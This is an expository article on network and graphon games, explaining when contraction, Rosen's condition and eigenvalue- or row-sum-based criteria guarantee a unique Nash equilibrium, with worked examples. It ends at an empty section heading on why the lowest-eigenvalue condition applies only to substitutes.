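# Unique or multiple equilibria in large network games: contraction conditions and their limits

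## Network games, graphon games and the number of equilibria

A network game is a game-theoretic model of people, firms or towns whose choices affect one another through a network of links. Each player chooses an action, and their payoff depends on that action and on a weighted sum of the actions of their neighbours, the players they are linked to. Economists use network games to study effort among school friends, crime, the adoption of new technology, competition between firms, and goods such as parks or research results that benefit whoever is nearby. A graphon game is a network game with a continuum of players, so many that no single player's action affects another's payoff. It models networks too large to map.

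The usual solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, which is a list of actions, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Some network games have exactly one equilibrium, while others have three, many thousands or a whole line of them. A small change in how strongly neighbours affect each other can change the number. Some researchers add assumptions that rule out more than one equilibrium, while others keep the assumptions weak and accept that there may be several.

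### Players, payoffs and best responses

Number the players 1 to n and let s_i be player i's action, here a number that cannot fall below zero, such as hours of study or money spent. The interaction matrix G is a square table whose entry G_ij measures how strongly player j's action affects player i, with a zero where there is no link. Player i's local aggregate is the weighted sum

z_i = G_i1 s_1 + G_i2 s_2 + … + G_in s_n,

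and the payoff is a function U(s_i, z_i). Whatever the others do therefore reaches player i through the single number z_i. Parise and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Analysis and Interventions in Large Network Games*, a survey of the field, name this as the restriction that separates network games from games in general.

A player's best response is the action, or set of actions, that maximises the payoff for a given local aggregate. In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response to the local aggregate that the others' actions produce. An equilibrium is thus a fixed point of the map that takes the players' actions to the best responses to the resulting local aggregates. Counting equilibria therefore means counting fixed points, and most of the theorems in this area are fixed-point theorems in an economic setting.

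One payoff function dominates the literature, the linear-quadratic one:

U(s, z) = −s²/2 + s(αz + θ).

The number θ is the return on the first unit of effort when the neighbours do nothing. The term αz is what the neighbours add to that return or take away from it, and s²/2 is a cost that rises faster and faster with effort. The derivative with respect to s is −s + αz + θ, which is zero at s = αz + θ. Since actions cannot be negative, the best response is

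s = max(0, αz + θ).

Raising the local aggregate by one unit changes this best response by α, as long as the player's action is nonzero. The size of this change, |α|, is the interaction strength. Work on finite networks usually uses δ for the strength, with the sign in front, while work on graphon games keeps α.

The linear-quadratic form is attractive because, when every player is active, finding an equilibrium only takes solving a set of linear equations. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, worked out what the form assumes about players whose neighbours influence them separately, so that one neighbour's effect does not depend on what another is doing. Three further conditions then determine the form. First, one more unit from one neighbour must always be worth the same fixed number of units from another. Second, best responses must be linear. Third, if one action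 is best against one set of neighbours' choices and a second action is best against another set, the player must be indifferent between the two actions when the neighbours' choices are exactly halfway between those sets. Root and Sadler add that economists increasingly agree that the form is too restrictive for many applications, which is one reason the theorems about uniqueness and existence cover a general U(s, z).

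When α is positive, actions are strategic complements, meaning that a player's best action rises when the neighbours do more. The standard example is effort among friends, since studying is easier, or idleness more embarrassing, when one's friends study. When α is negative, actions are strategic substitutes, and a player's best action falls when the neighbours do more. The standard example is a local public good, which one player provides and the neighbours also enjoy. Farmers who can watch the field next door, for instance, have less reason to try a new seed themselves, and *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2014) points to evidence of such free riding in India during the Green Revolution. Firms in the same industry can play either kind of game, with complements if they compete by setting prices and substitutes if they compete by setting quantities.

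The payoff in the public good game is usually not linear-quadratic but a concave benefit from the sum of one's own effort and δ times the neighbours' effort, minus a constant cost per unit of one's own effort. Each player wants this sum to reach a certain level and makes up whatever the neighbours leave short, so the best response is again a constant minus δz, or zero if that is negative. Games with the same best responses have the same equilibria, so results about the number of equilibria carry over from one game to the other. Results about welfare do not, because a neighbour's effort raises a player's payoff in the public good game and lowers it in the quantity-setting game.

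### Two neighbours

The smallest interesting network has two players and one link. Let their efforts x and y be substitutes, with θ = 1 for both:

x = max(0, 1 − δy), y = max(0, 1 − δx).

Suppose both players are active. Then x = 1 − δy and y = 1 − δx, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves (1 − δ)(x − y) = 0. Unless δ is exactly 1, the two efforts must be equal, and each is 1/(1 + δ). Now suppose that the second player does nothing. The first then chooses 1, and doing nothing is a best response to that only if 1 − δ is zero or less. (Both doing nothing is never an equilibrium, since each would want to choose 1.) The full list is therefore:

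- For δ below 1 there is one equilibrium, in which each player chooses 1/(1 + δ).
- At δ = 1 both equations reduce to x + y = 1, and every split of one unit of effort is an equilibrium: half each, a third and two thirds, all and nothing.
- For δ above 1 there are three equilibria: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the symmetric one with 1/(1 + δ) each.

*Convergence in Games with Continua of Equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2018) uses the middle case as its simplest example of a game whose equilibria form an unbroken line.

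The players' successive responses show why 1 is the dividing value. At δ = 1/2, each player would choose 1 if alone, subtracts 1/2 because of the neighbour's effort, adds back 1/4 because the neighbour has also cut back, and so on. The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − … is 2/3, or 1/(1 + δ). With complements of the same strength, all the signs are positive and the sum is 2. Golub (2018), in *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses*, writes the equilibrium of a game of complements on any network as a sum of this kind, with one term for each length of walk along the links. When δ reaches 1, the terms stop shrinking. In the game of substitutes, a small extra effort by one player then leads the other to cut effort by at least as much, which leads the first to increase it by at least as much again. Above 1, the symmetric equilibrium still exists, but the slightest disturbance moves the pair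 away from it, towards one of the two outcomes in which one player makes all the effort.

In larger networks, the threshold of 1 is replaced by one that depends on the eigenvalues of the interaction matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales certain patterns of actions when it turns them into local aggregates. The largest eigenvalue measures how strongly the network feeds back a change that all players make in the same direction. The lowest, which is negative in a symmetric network, measures how strongly the network passes a change back and forth between two groups that move in opposite directions. For the pair, these eigenvalues are 1 and −1. If both players add a unit, each sees its neighbour's action rise by one unit, and if one adds a unit while the other drops one, each sees the reverse of its own change. Bramoullé and colleagues proved that when all players have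 the same number of neighbours, a game of substitutes like this one has a single equilibrium exactly when δ is below 1 divided by the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue. For the pair, this condition is again δ < 1.

### Graphons

Real social networks can have millions of members. Mapping them is expensive and often impossible for privacy reasons, and the equilibrium problem gets harder as the number of players grows. A graphon removes the need for a map. It is a function W(x, y) that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of points x and y in [0, 1]. Each point is a player, and W(x, y) is the strength of the interaction between players x and y.

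Otsuka (2025), in *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games*, describes two ways to interpret a graphon. In the first, a graphon is the limit of a sequence of ever larger networks in which the share of every small pattern, such as triangles, converges to a fixed value. In the second, it is a rule for generating networks, which picks n points at random between 0 and 1 and links each pair x and y with probability W(x, y). A finite game on a network generated this way is a sampled network game.

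In a graphon game the local aggregate of player x is an integral in place of a sum,

z(x) = ∫ W(x, y) s(y) dy,

and the map that turns the action profile s into these aggregates, the graphon operator, plays the part of the matrix G. It has eigenvalues too. Since the integral is an average over the population, the matching finite game divides the sum over neighbours by the number of players. Without that division the aggregates would swell merely because the network had grown.

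A graphon W can be drawn as a square in shades of grey, darker where W is higher. The simplest graphon is constant, W = p, and its square is one even shade. Networks sampled from it are Erdős–Rényi random graphs, in which every pair of players has the same chance p of a link. Under this graphon, every player has the same local aggregate, p times the average action. With linear-quadratic payoffs and strategic complements, everyone plays θ/(1 − αp) in equilibrium, provided that αp < 1.

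A two-community graphon has two dark blocks on the diagonal and two pale ones off it. Parise and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Graphon games*, the paper that introduced these games, give an example with communities of 75 and 25 per cent of the population, a link rate of 0.8 within a community and 0.1 across, and suggest friendships in a school as an interpretation. With their values α = 0.8 and θ = 1, the equilibrium has one action a for the large community and one action b for the small:

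a = 1 + 0.8(0.8 × 0.75a + 0.1 × 0.25b)
b = 1 + 0.8(0.1 × 0.75a + 0.8 × 0.25b)

The solution is about 1.97 for a and 1.33 for b, found from two equations rather than one for each pupil. Members of the large community do more because they have more friends (62.5 per cent of the population on average, against 27.5) and efforts are complements here. Parise and Ozdaglar also sampled finite networks from this graphon and computed their equilibria. With 16 players the efforts were scattered, though the smaller community already tended to do less. With 100 and 250 players the gap between the communities was stark and efforts looked almost deterministic.

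### What several equilibria do to a prediction

In the two-player example, suppose a small subsidy raises θ from 1 to 1.2 for the first player only. At δ = 1/2 the model gives a unique prediction, with the first player's effort rising from 0.67 to 0.93 and the second's falling from 0.67 to 0.53. At δ = 2 the effect depends on which equilibrium the pair was in before the subsidy.

| Equilibrium before the subsidy | After the subsidy |
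|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.33, 0.33) | (0.27, 0.47) |

The same subsidy raises the recipient's effort, leaves it at zero, or lowers it, depending on the equilibrium. One can discard the last row by arguing that no real pair would stay at such an unstable equilibrium, but the payoffs and the network do not determine which of the other two the pair plays.

The number of equilibria can grow quickly with the size of the network. Ten separate pairs with δ = 2 have 3^10 = 59,049 equilibria between them. Connected networks can also have many. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, note that in the public good game with δ = 1 every connected network has several equilibria, and that their number can grow exponentially with the number of players. Multiple equilibria complicate estimation as well as forecasting. Bramoullé and colleagues show that the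 usual regressions for peer effects can give wrong estimates of how much friends influence one another, because they do not allow for more than one equilibrium. To avoid such problems, *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025), which studies a planner who steers the players, adopts assumptions that guarantee a unique equilibrium.

Those assumptions belong to the family that produces one equilibrium. This family requires the payoff to be strongly concave in the player's own action, meaning that the payoff curve bends downwards at no less than some fixed rate. Each local aggregate then has a single best response, which changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the aggregate. The family also requires the contraction condition, that interaction strength times the largest eigenvalue of the interaction matrix or graphon operator be below 1. Together these requirements make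 the best-response map a contraction, meaning that it shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor, so it has exactly one fixed point. Parise and Ozdaglar brought this approach to graphon games, and *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) applies a version of it to networks where each player has finitely many neighbours.

The other family requires only that payoffs be continuous and quasi-concave, on convex and bounded action sets. Quasi-concave means that the actions at least as good as any given one form a convex set, which is an interval when actions are single numbers. A payoff curve may then have a flat top, so that a whole range of actions is equally good for a player. Fixed-point theorems still guarantee at least one equilibrium. This has long been known for finite network games, and Otsuka proved it for graphon games under the same conditions. These theorems do not determine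 how many equilibria there are.

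## How strong concavity and weak interaction give one equilibrium

The proof that a finite network game has only one equilibrium uses the product of two bounds. The first, from the payoff function, limits how far a player's best response can move when the local aggregate changes. The second, from the network, limits how far the local aggregates can move when actions change. If the product is below 1, the best-response map is a contraction.

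### How far a best response can move

Write m(s, z) for the marginal payoff, the derivative of U(s, z) with respect to the player's own action s. Two constants describe it:

- The payoff is strongly concave with constant α_U if (m(s, z) − m(t, z))(s − t) ≤ −α_U(s − t)² for all actions s and t and every aggregate z. Each extra unit of the player's own action then lowers the marginal payoff by at least α_U.
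- The marginal payoff is Lipschitz in the aggregate with constant ℓ_U if |m(s, z) − m(s, z′)| ≤ ℓ_U|z − z′|. A change of one unit in the aggregate then moves the marginal payoff by at most ℓ_U.

With the linear-quadratic payoff, m(s, z) = −s + αz + θ, so α_U is 1 and ℓ_U is |α|. (Despite the similar symbol, α_U has nothing to do with α.)

Let s be the best response to z, and t the best response to z′. When the aggregate is z, moving from s a little way towards t cannot pay, so m(s, z)(t − s) ≤ 0. For the same reason m(t, z′)(s − t) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

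(m(t, z′) − m(s, z))(t − s) ≥ 0.

The difference in marginal payoffs has a part due to the aggregate, m(t, z′) − m(t, z), and a part due to the player's own action, m(t, z) − m(s, z). Multiplied by t − s, the own-action part is at most −α_U(t − s)², by strong concavity, and the aggregate part is at most ℓ_U|z′ − z||t − s|. Their sum can reach zero only if α_U(t − s)² ≤ ℓ_U|z′ − z||t − s|. Dividing by α_U|t − s| leaves

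|t − s| ≤ (ℓ_U/α_U)|z′ − z|.

So the interaction strength is at most ℓ_U/α_U. For linear-quadratic payoffs this ratio is exactly |α|, but for other payoffs it can be larger than necessary. In the public good game, for instance, if the second derivative of the benefit from s + δz ranges between −1 and −3, then α_U is 1 and ℓ_U is 3δ, although the best response never moves by more than δ per unit of the aggregate. The rest of the proof needs only some bound on how much the best response moves, so δ can replace 3δ.

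### From one player to the whole network

Take two profiles s and s′, each a list of n actions. Let the distance between them be the Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The local aggregates under the two profiles differ by G(s − s′). The spectral norm ‖G‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix G can lengthen a list of numbers, so the aggregates are at most ‖G‖ times as far apart as the actions. If influence is mutual and no entry of G is negative, this norm equals the largest eigenvalue. Each player's best response then moves by at most ℓ_U/α_U times the change in that player's own aggregate. Squaring and adding up over players gives

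distance between the best responses ≤ ρ × distance between s and s′, where ρ = (ℓ_U/α_U)‖G‖.

The contraction condition is ρ < 1. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, prove uniqueness under the same inequality, and their version also covers players who each choose several quantities at once. The sign of the interaction plays no role, so the condition works for complements, for substitutes, and for games in which a player's response first rises and then falls. (Other measures of distance lead to other conditions on the network.)

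By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction that maps a closed set into itself has exactly one fixed point. Two fixed points a distance d apart would have to satisfy d ≤ ρd, where ρ < 1 is the contraction factor, so d must be zero. Applying the map repeatedly from any starting profile in the set leads to the fixed point. If the first round moves the profile by d₁, the second moves it by at most ρd₁, the third by at most ρ²d₁, and so on. These distances have a finite sum, so the profiles converge to a limit, which the map leaves unchanged. After k rounds, the profile is at most ρ^k d₁/(1 − ρ) from the fixed point.

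None of this requires actions to be bounded above. Fixed-point theorems such as Brouwer's guarantee an equilibrium only when the action sets are bounded, but Banach's needs only closed sets, as Parise and Ozdaglar point out in their work on graphon games. This matters in games of complements, where friends raise each other's effort and the linear-quadratic payoff sets no upper limit on it.

*Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* applies the same argument to infinitely many players. Because a sum of squared differences could then be infinite, the distance between two profiles becomes the largest difference for any single player. Players in this model respond to the average of their neighbours' actions, and averaging cannot increase the largest difference. The network's factor is therefore 1, and the condition is ℓ_U/α_U < 1.

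The geometric error bound implies that, in a very large network, distant players have little influence on a player's equilibrium action. When everyone starts from zero, a player's action after k rounds depends only on the players fewer than k links away, and by the bound that action is already close to the equilibrium one. If no action exceeds M in size, solving the game for only the players within k links of a given player gives that player's equilibrium action with an error of at most 2ρ^k M. With ρ = 1/2 and M = 1, the error is below 0.01 when k = 8.

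### Three players in a line

Put three players in a line, so that the middle one has two neighbours and each end player has one. Efforts are complements with δ = 0.5 and θ = 1, and each player's best response is

x = 1 + 0.5 × (sum of the neighbours' efforts).

The largest eigenvalue of this network is √2, so ρ = 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. If all three start at zero and best-respond at the same time, they move as follows.

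| Round | Each end player | Middle player | Distance from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.12 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 3 | 1.46 |

The limit is (3, 4, 3). The distance to it is multiplied by 0.71 in every round, so it halves every two rounds and is below 0.006 after twenty.

The guarantee is that the whole profile moves closer to equilibrium each round, though a single player may move further away. At (10, 0, 10), the middle player is 4 below the equilibrium effort, and one round later, at (1, 11, 1), that player is 7 above it. The end players go from 7 above to 2 below, and the profile's overall distance from equilibrium falls from 10.7 to 7.5.

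Uniqueness holds for every δ below 1/√2 (about 0.707), but the equilibrium is very sensitive to δ just below that value. It is about (35, 50, 35) at δ = 0.69 and (85, 120, 85) at δ = 0.70. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* gives a formula that explains this increase. In a linear-quadratic game without a floor on actions, one can split the players' standalone returns (their θ's) into patterns that correspond to the eigenvalues λ of the network. The equilibrium multiplies each pattern by 1/(1 − δλ). For the largest eigenvalue of the line, this multiplier is 3.4 at δ = 0.5 and about 99 at δ = 0.70.

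### Walks and Bonacich centrality

The rounds in the table are also partial sums of a series. When all players are active, the equilibrium of a linear-quadratic game of complements solves s = δGs + θ, and repeated substitution gives

s = θ(1 + δG1 + δ²G²1 + δ³G³1 + …),

where 1 stands for a list of ones. The i-th entry of G^k 1 is the number of walks of k steps that start at player i and follow the links, with repeat visits allowed. This is the sum over walks that Golub used. An end player of the line has 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, … walks of length 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, … Weighting these by powers of one half gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + … = 3. The middle player has 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, … walks, and the weighted sum is 4. Each round of best responses adds the walks that are one step longer.

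Sociologists knew this weighted count before economists did. Phillip Bonacich proposed it in 1987 as an index of a person's influence or power in a network, and it now bears the name Bonacich centrality. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, proved that it is also what players do in equilibrium. Their payoff is

θx_i − ½(β − γ)x_i² − γx_i(x_1 + … + x_n) + λx_i(g_i1 x_1 + … + g_in x_n).

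Here β measures how fast a player's own returns fall, λ how much linked players encourage each other, and γ how much everyone's effort discourages everyone else's, linked or not. In the usual example, crime, friends who offend make offending easier, while a high overall level of crime makes it harder. Ballester and colleagues proved that if β exceeds λ times the largest eigenvalue of the network, there is exactly one equilibrium. Every player is active in it, and player i chooses θb_i/(β + γb), where b_i is i's Bonacich centrality with weight λ/β per step and b is the sum of all the centralities.

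The condition does not involve γ, so it can hold however strong the discouragement is. A contraction proof would fail for large γ, because best responses would react too strongly to others' efforts. Ballester and colleagues instead invert the matrix of the linear system, which yields the only equilibrium in which everyone is active. They then rule out equilibria in which some players do nothing. If only some players were active, their efforts would follow the same formula on the smaller network that connects them, whose largest eigenvalue is no greater than the full network's. Those efforts are positive only if θ exceeds γ times their total. An idle player would then gain by starting to exert effort, since that player faces the same discouragement and possibly some encouragement from active neighbours.

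When a single equilibrium is guaranteed, a planner can ask which player's removal would cut total effort the most. Ballester and colleagues call this person the key player, who need not be the most active one. In their example, one player links two close-knit groups of five, with ties to two members of each. The uniqueness condition is λ/β < 0.213. At λ/β = 0.1, this bridge player has centrality 1.75 and each of the four neighbors has 1.88, and removing one of the neighbors cuts total effort the most. At 0.2, the neighbors are still more central (9.17 against 8.33), but removing the bridge player cuts effort more because so many of the other players' long walks pass through that player. Removing a player never raises the largest eigenvalue, so the remaining game also has a single equilibrium to compare with the original.

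### Why strict concavity is not enough

A strictly concave payoff already gives each aggregate a single best response, so one might hope that strict concavity and a very weak interaction would be enough. They are not. Take two linked players who may choose any real number, with the payoff

U(s, z) = −s⁴/4 + κsz,

where κ is positive and z is the other player's action. The payoff is strictly concave in s. Its derivative is −s³ + κz, so the best response is the cube root of κz. An equilibrium requires x³ = κy and y³ = κx. The two actions must be equal, because if x were larger than y, then x³ would be larger than y³ and so κy larger than κx. That leaves x³ = κx, which has three solutions: 0, √κ and −√κ. There are three equilibria however small κ is, and two of them survive if actions cannot be negative.

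Strong concavity fails at zero because the payoff's second derivative in the player's own action, −3s², vanishes there. No positive α_U exists, so the ratio ℓ_U/α_U has no finite value. For κ = 0.01, the best response to a neighbour's action of 0.001 is about 0.022, more than twenty times as large. The next best responses are about 0.060, 0.084 and 0.094, and the players' actions converge to 0.1.

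Adding a quadratic cost, −εs²/2, restores a unique equilibrium if ε is large enough. With this cost, α_U is ε, ℓ_U is κ, and the pair's largest eigenvalue is 1, so the contraction condition is κ < ε. The equilibria now solve s³ + εs = κs. Zero is the only solution when κ ≤ ε, and when κ > ε there are again three, at 0 and ±√(κ − ε). In this game, the contraction condition therefore covers every case with a unique equilibrium except κ = ε.

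### Rosen's condition

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that every "strictly concave game" has a unique equilibrium. The quartic game is no counterexample, because the phrase refers to a condition on all the players' payoffs together, which later writers call diagonal strict concavity. Write m_i(x) for player i's marginal payoff at the profile x. The condition is that for any two different profiles x and y,

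(m_1(x) − m_1(y))(x_1 − y_1) + … + (m_n(x) − m_n(y))(x_n − y_n) < 0.

Rosen also allows a fixed positive weight on each player's term. Uniqueness follows without requiring any map to be a contraction. If x and y were two different equilibria, no player could gain by moving from x_i towards y_i or from y_i towards x_i, so m_i(x)(y_i − x_i) ≤ 0 and m_i(y)(x_i − y_i) ≤ 0. Adding these inequalities over all players shows that the sum above is at least zero, which contradicts the condition.

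Whenever the contraction condition holds, so does Rosen's, since the sum is then at most −(α_U − ℓ_U‖G‖) times the squared distance between x and y. The reverse is false. Consider four players, all linked to one another, whose efforts are substitutes, with the best response

x = max(0, 1 − 0.5 × (sum of the other three)).

The largest eigenvalue of this network is 3, so ρ is 1.5 and the contraction condition fails. But with d_i = x_i − y_i, Rosen's sum is −½(d_1² + … + d_4²) − ½(d_1 + … + d_4)², which is negative whenever the profiles x and y differ. So the equilibrium is unique, and every player chooses 0.4 in it.

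This game lacks the convergence that a contraction guarantees. If all four players start at 0 and respond at the same moment, they all jump to 1, then all drop back to 0, and repeat this forever. If they instead adjust gradually, each moving toward the best response at a speed proportional to the gap, they approach 0.4. Parise and Ozdaglar proved that such gradual adjustment converges under a slightly stronger version of Rosen's condition when payoffs are quadratic in the player's own action. Their version also guarantees that an equilibrium exists when action sets are unbounded, a case that Rosen's existence proof does not cover. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) weakens Rosen's condition to cover some further concave games.

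Even Rosen's condition is stronger than uniqueness requires, as Parise and Ozdaglar's model of a race between two players shows. Efforts lie between 1 and 5, and the best response to a rival's effort z is 1 + γz(5 − z), capped at 5. It rises with the rival's effort up to 2.5 and falls after that. The response is steepest at z = 5, where its slope is −5γ, so the contraction condition holds only for γ below 0.2, and Rosen's condition also fails above that value. But equilibrium efforts are well below 5. At γ = 0.3 both players choose about 2.84, where the slope is only −0.2, and this is the only equilibrium. The equilibrium remains unique until γ reaches 0.4866, where the slope at the shared effort is −1. Beyond that value two more equilibria appear, in which one player works hard and the other does much less.

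## Three measures of the network: spectral norm, row sum and lowest eigenvalue

The contraction condition uses the network's spectral norm, which makes it much too strict for some networks. The four mutually linked players who each choose 0.4 have a single equilibrium even though ρ is 1.5. In the 2019 journal version of their framework paper, Parise and Ozdaglar compare the spectral norm with two other measures, the largest row sum of the interaction matrix and the size of its lowest eigenvalue. They replace the best-response map with an inequality in the players' marginal costs. That inequality can have a single solution even when best responses do not contract.

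### Equilibrium as an inequality

Let F_i(x) be player i's marginal cost at the profile x, which is the marginal payoff m_i(x) with its sign reversed, and let F(x) be the list of all n marginal costs. At an equilibrium x̄, player i cannot gain by moving a little way towards any other allowed action x_i, so

F_i(x̄)(x_i − x̄_i) ≥ 0 for every allowed x_i.

A player whose action lies strictly inside the allowed range can move either way, so that player's marginal cost must be zero. A player at the floor can only move up, so the marginal cost there may be positive. Adding the inequalities over all players gives

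F_1(x̄)(x_1 − x̄_1) + … + F_n(x̄)(x_n − x̄_n) ≥ 0 for every allowed profile x.

Mathematicians call this a variational inequality. When each player's payoff is concave in their own action, every solution is also an equilibrium, because choosing an x that differs from x̄ only in one player's action gives that player's own inequality. In the two-player game of substitutes with δ = 2, for example, the marginal costs are x + 2y − 1 and y + 2x − 1, which equal 0 and 1 at the equilibrium (1, 0). The first player has no reason to change its action, and the second, already at zero, would lose by doing more.

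If players influence each other symmetrically, F may be the slope of a single function, called the potential, and Bramoullé and colleagues find equilibria by maximising it. The inequality can still be used when no potential exists, for instance when one player influences another but is not influenced in return.

### Three properties of the marginal costs

Take two different profiles x and y, and for each player form the product

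t_i = (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i).

The term t_i is positive when player i's marginal cost is higher at the profile in which that player does more. If x and y were both equilibria, every t_i would be zero or negative, by the argument that proves Rosen's theorem. So there can be only one equilibrium if, for any two different profiles, at least one player's t_i is positive. Parise and Ozdaglar use three properties that ensure this. In each, ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance and η is a positive number that does not depend on x or y.

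- F is strongly monotone if t_1 + … + t_n ≥ η‖x − y‖².
- F is a uniform block P-function if the largest t_i is at least η‖x − y‖².
- F is a uniform P-function if the same holds after splitting each t_i into separate products for each quantity the player chooses, and taking the largest of those.

Strong monotonicity is the strongest of the three properties. If n products add up to at least η‖x − y‖², the largest is at least (η/n)‖x − y‖², so a strongly monotone F is also a uniform block P-function, with constant η/n. The same reasoning, applied to the quantities that one player chooses, shows that a uniform block P-function is also a uniform P-function. When each player chooses a single number, the two P-properties are the same. Strong monotonicity is also Rosen's condition with equal weights and a margin η, and it is the "slightly stronger version" under which gradual adjustment converges.

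The weaker properties work for fewer kinds of action set. Strong monotonicity allows any closed convex set of action profiles. The block property also requires that each player's options do not depend on what others choose. The uniform P-function property requires each quantity to have its own interval, which excludes a student who divides a fixed number of hours between study and paid work. In all three cases an equilibrium exists even if actions have no upper limit.

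### Three conditions on the network

Let κ1 be the slowest rate at which any player's marginal cost rises with the player's own action, and κ2 the fastest rate at which any player's marginal cost changes with the local aggregate. These are the constants α_U and ℓ_U from the contraction proof, taken over all players. Each of the three conditions has the form

κ1 − κ2 w(G) > 0,

where w(G) is one of three numbers:

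- the spectral norm ‖G‖, which gives back the contraction condition ρ < 1;
- the largest row sum, the greatest total influence that the network exerts on any one player;
- the size of the lowest eigenvalue, |λ_min(G)|, for symmetric networks only.

The spectral norm gives a short proof of strong monotonicity. The players' own actions contribute at least κ1‖x − y‖² to the sum of the t_i, and their neighbours' actions can reduce the sum by at most κ2‖G‖ ‖x − y‖². The margin η is therefore κ1 − κ2‖G‖.

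The row-sum condition comes from the contraction argument with distance measured as the largest change in any one player's action. If no action changes by more than d, then no local aggregate changes by more than d times the largest row sum, and no best response changes by more than κ2/κ1 times that. The condition does not imply strong monotonicity. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* uses the special case in which players respond to averages, so every row sums to 1.

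Both the spectral-norm condition and the row-sum condition guarantee that a game passes a test that Parise and Ozdaglar take from earlier work on general games. The test uses a matrix Υ with each player's own curvature on the diagonal. The other entries in a player's row are minus the strength with which each other player can affect them. The game passes if Υ is a P-matrix, meaning that every block formed by keeping the same rows and columns has a positive determinant. F is then a uniform block P-function, and the best-response map is a contraction when distance is measured by the largest change of any player, after dividing each player's change by a suitable fixed weight. Under either condition, players reach the equilibrium whether they respond simultaneously, respond in turn or adjust gradually.

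The lowest eigenvalue guarantees less, and only for substitutes.

| Measure | Games covered | Property of F | Gradual adjustment | Simultaneous best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | any | strongly monotone and uniform block P-function | converges | converge |
| Largest row sum | any | uniform block P-function | converges | converge |
| Lowest eigenvalue | substitutes, symmetric network, all players respond alike | strongly monotone | converges if own costs are quadratic | may cycle |
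| Lowest eigenvalue | substitutes, symmetric network, players respond differently, one action each | uniform P-function | converges from nearby if own costs are quadratic | may cycle |

(The entry "from nearby" also assumes that no player at a limit of the allowed range is exactly indifferent to moving off it.)

The four players with δ = 0.5, whose simultaneous responses cycle, meet the lowest-eigenvalue condition with a margin of 0.5, since their network's lowest eigenvalue is −1. If they respond one at a time, they converge, because each move raises the game's potential. Parise and Ozdaglar then change one player's best response to 1 + 1.5 × (sum of the other three). The others' effort now encourages this player, while this player's effort still discourages them. F remains strongly monotone, but the game no longer has a potential. In the only equilibrium, the changed player chooses about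 1.53 and the others about 0.12 each. But if the players start from zero and move in turn, they choose 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in the first round and 2.31, 0, 0 and 0 in the second, and then keep repeating these two rounds. Gradual adjustment still leads to the equilibrium.

### Which measure is smallest

A smaller w(G) means a weaker condition. Parise and Ozdaglar compare the measures on four small networks in which every link has weight 1.

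| Network with four players | Spectral norm | Largest row sum | Size of lowest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: everyone linked to everyone | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bipartite: two pairs, each player linked to both members of the other pair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One-way links, two players influencing each player | 2.29 | 2 | does not apply |
| One-way star: one player influences the other three | 1.73 | 1 | does not apply |

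In a complete network of N players, the spectral norm and the largest row sum are both N − 1, and the lowest eigenvalue is −1. In a star, the spectral norm is √(N − 1), the largest row sum is N − 1 and the lowest eigenvalue is −√(N − 1). If 101 people are all linked to one another and have linear best responses of strength δ, the conditions based on the spectral norm and the row sum guarantee uniqueness only for δ below 0.01. If efforts are substitutes, the condition based on the lowest eigenvalue guarantees it for every δ below 1.

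On symmetric networks, the spectral norm is never above the largest row sum, so using the row sum instead gives no improvement. Since no player is linked to themselves, the diagonal of G is zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and the lowest one is negative. In a matrix without negative entries, no eigenvalue is larger in size than the largest one, so |λ_min(G)| is at most ‖G‖. Preciado, Oh and Jadbabaie (2011), in *Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks*, add that it is strictly smaller whenever no connected part of the network is bipartite, meaning split into two sides with links only between them. In a bipartite network, reversing the sign of the largest eigenvalue's eigenvector on one side gives another eigenvector, whose eigenvalue has the same size but the opposite sign. For these networks, the lowest eigenvalue therefore gives no improvement over the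 contraction condition, even for substitutes.

When influence runs one way, either the spectral norm or the row sum can be smaller. In a star where the centre influences the N − 1 other players but none of them influences the centre, a unit change by the centre shifts each of their aggregates by one unit. The Euclidean length of this shift is √(N − 1), which is the spectral norm, while the largest single shift is 1, which is the row sum. If the arrows are reversed, the spectral norm stays at √(N − 1) but the row sum rises to N − 1. Row sums therefore suit networks where a few people influence many and nobody responds to very many.

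Parise and Ozdaglar give an example with complements in which one player is a trend-setter, who influences the others much more than anyone else does. The spectral norm of the network is 1.7437 and its largest row sum is 1.2. The spectral norm condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for δ below 0.5735, and the row sum condition guarantees one for δ below 0.8333. The row sum is also useful in the race model with γ, where every player responds to a weighted average of the others. All rows sum to 1, so the bound γ < 0.2 found for two players holds for any number of players, however unequal their influence.

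Neither norm gives the exact limit. When all players respond with the same strength δ and have own curvature 1, the table Υ is I − δG, where I is the identity matrix, and it passes the test exactly when δ times the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1. For a network with one-way links, this eigenvalue can be far below both norms. In the one-way star it is zero, so Υ passes the test at every δ. The equilibrium is unique because the central player responds to nobody and so has one best action, and everyone else has one best response to it.

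### Why the lowest eigenvalue works only for substitutes

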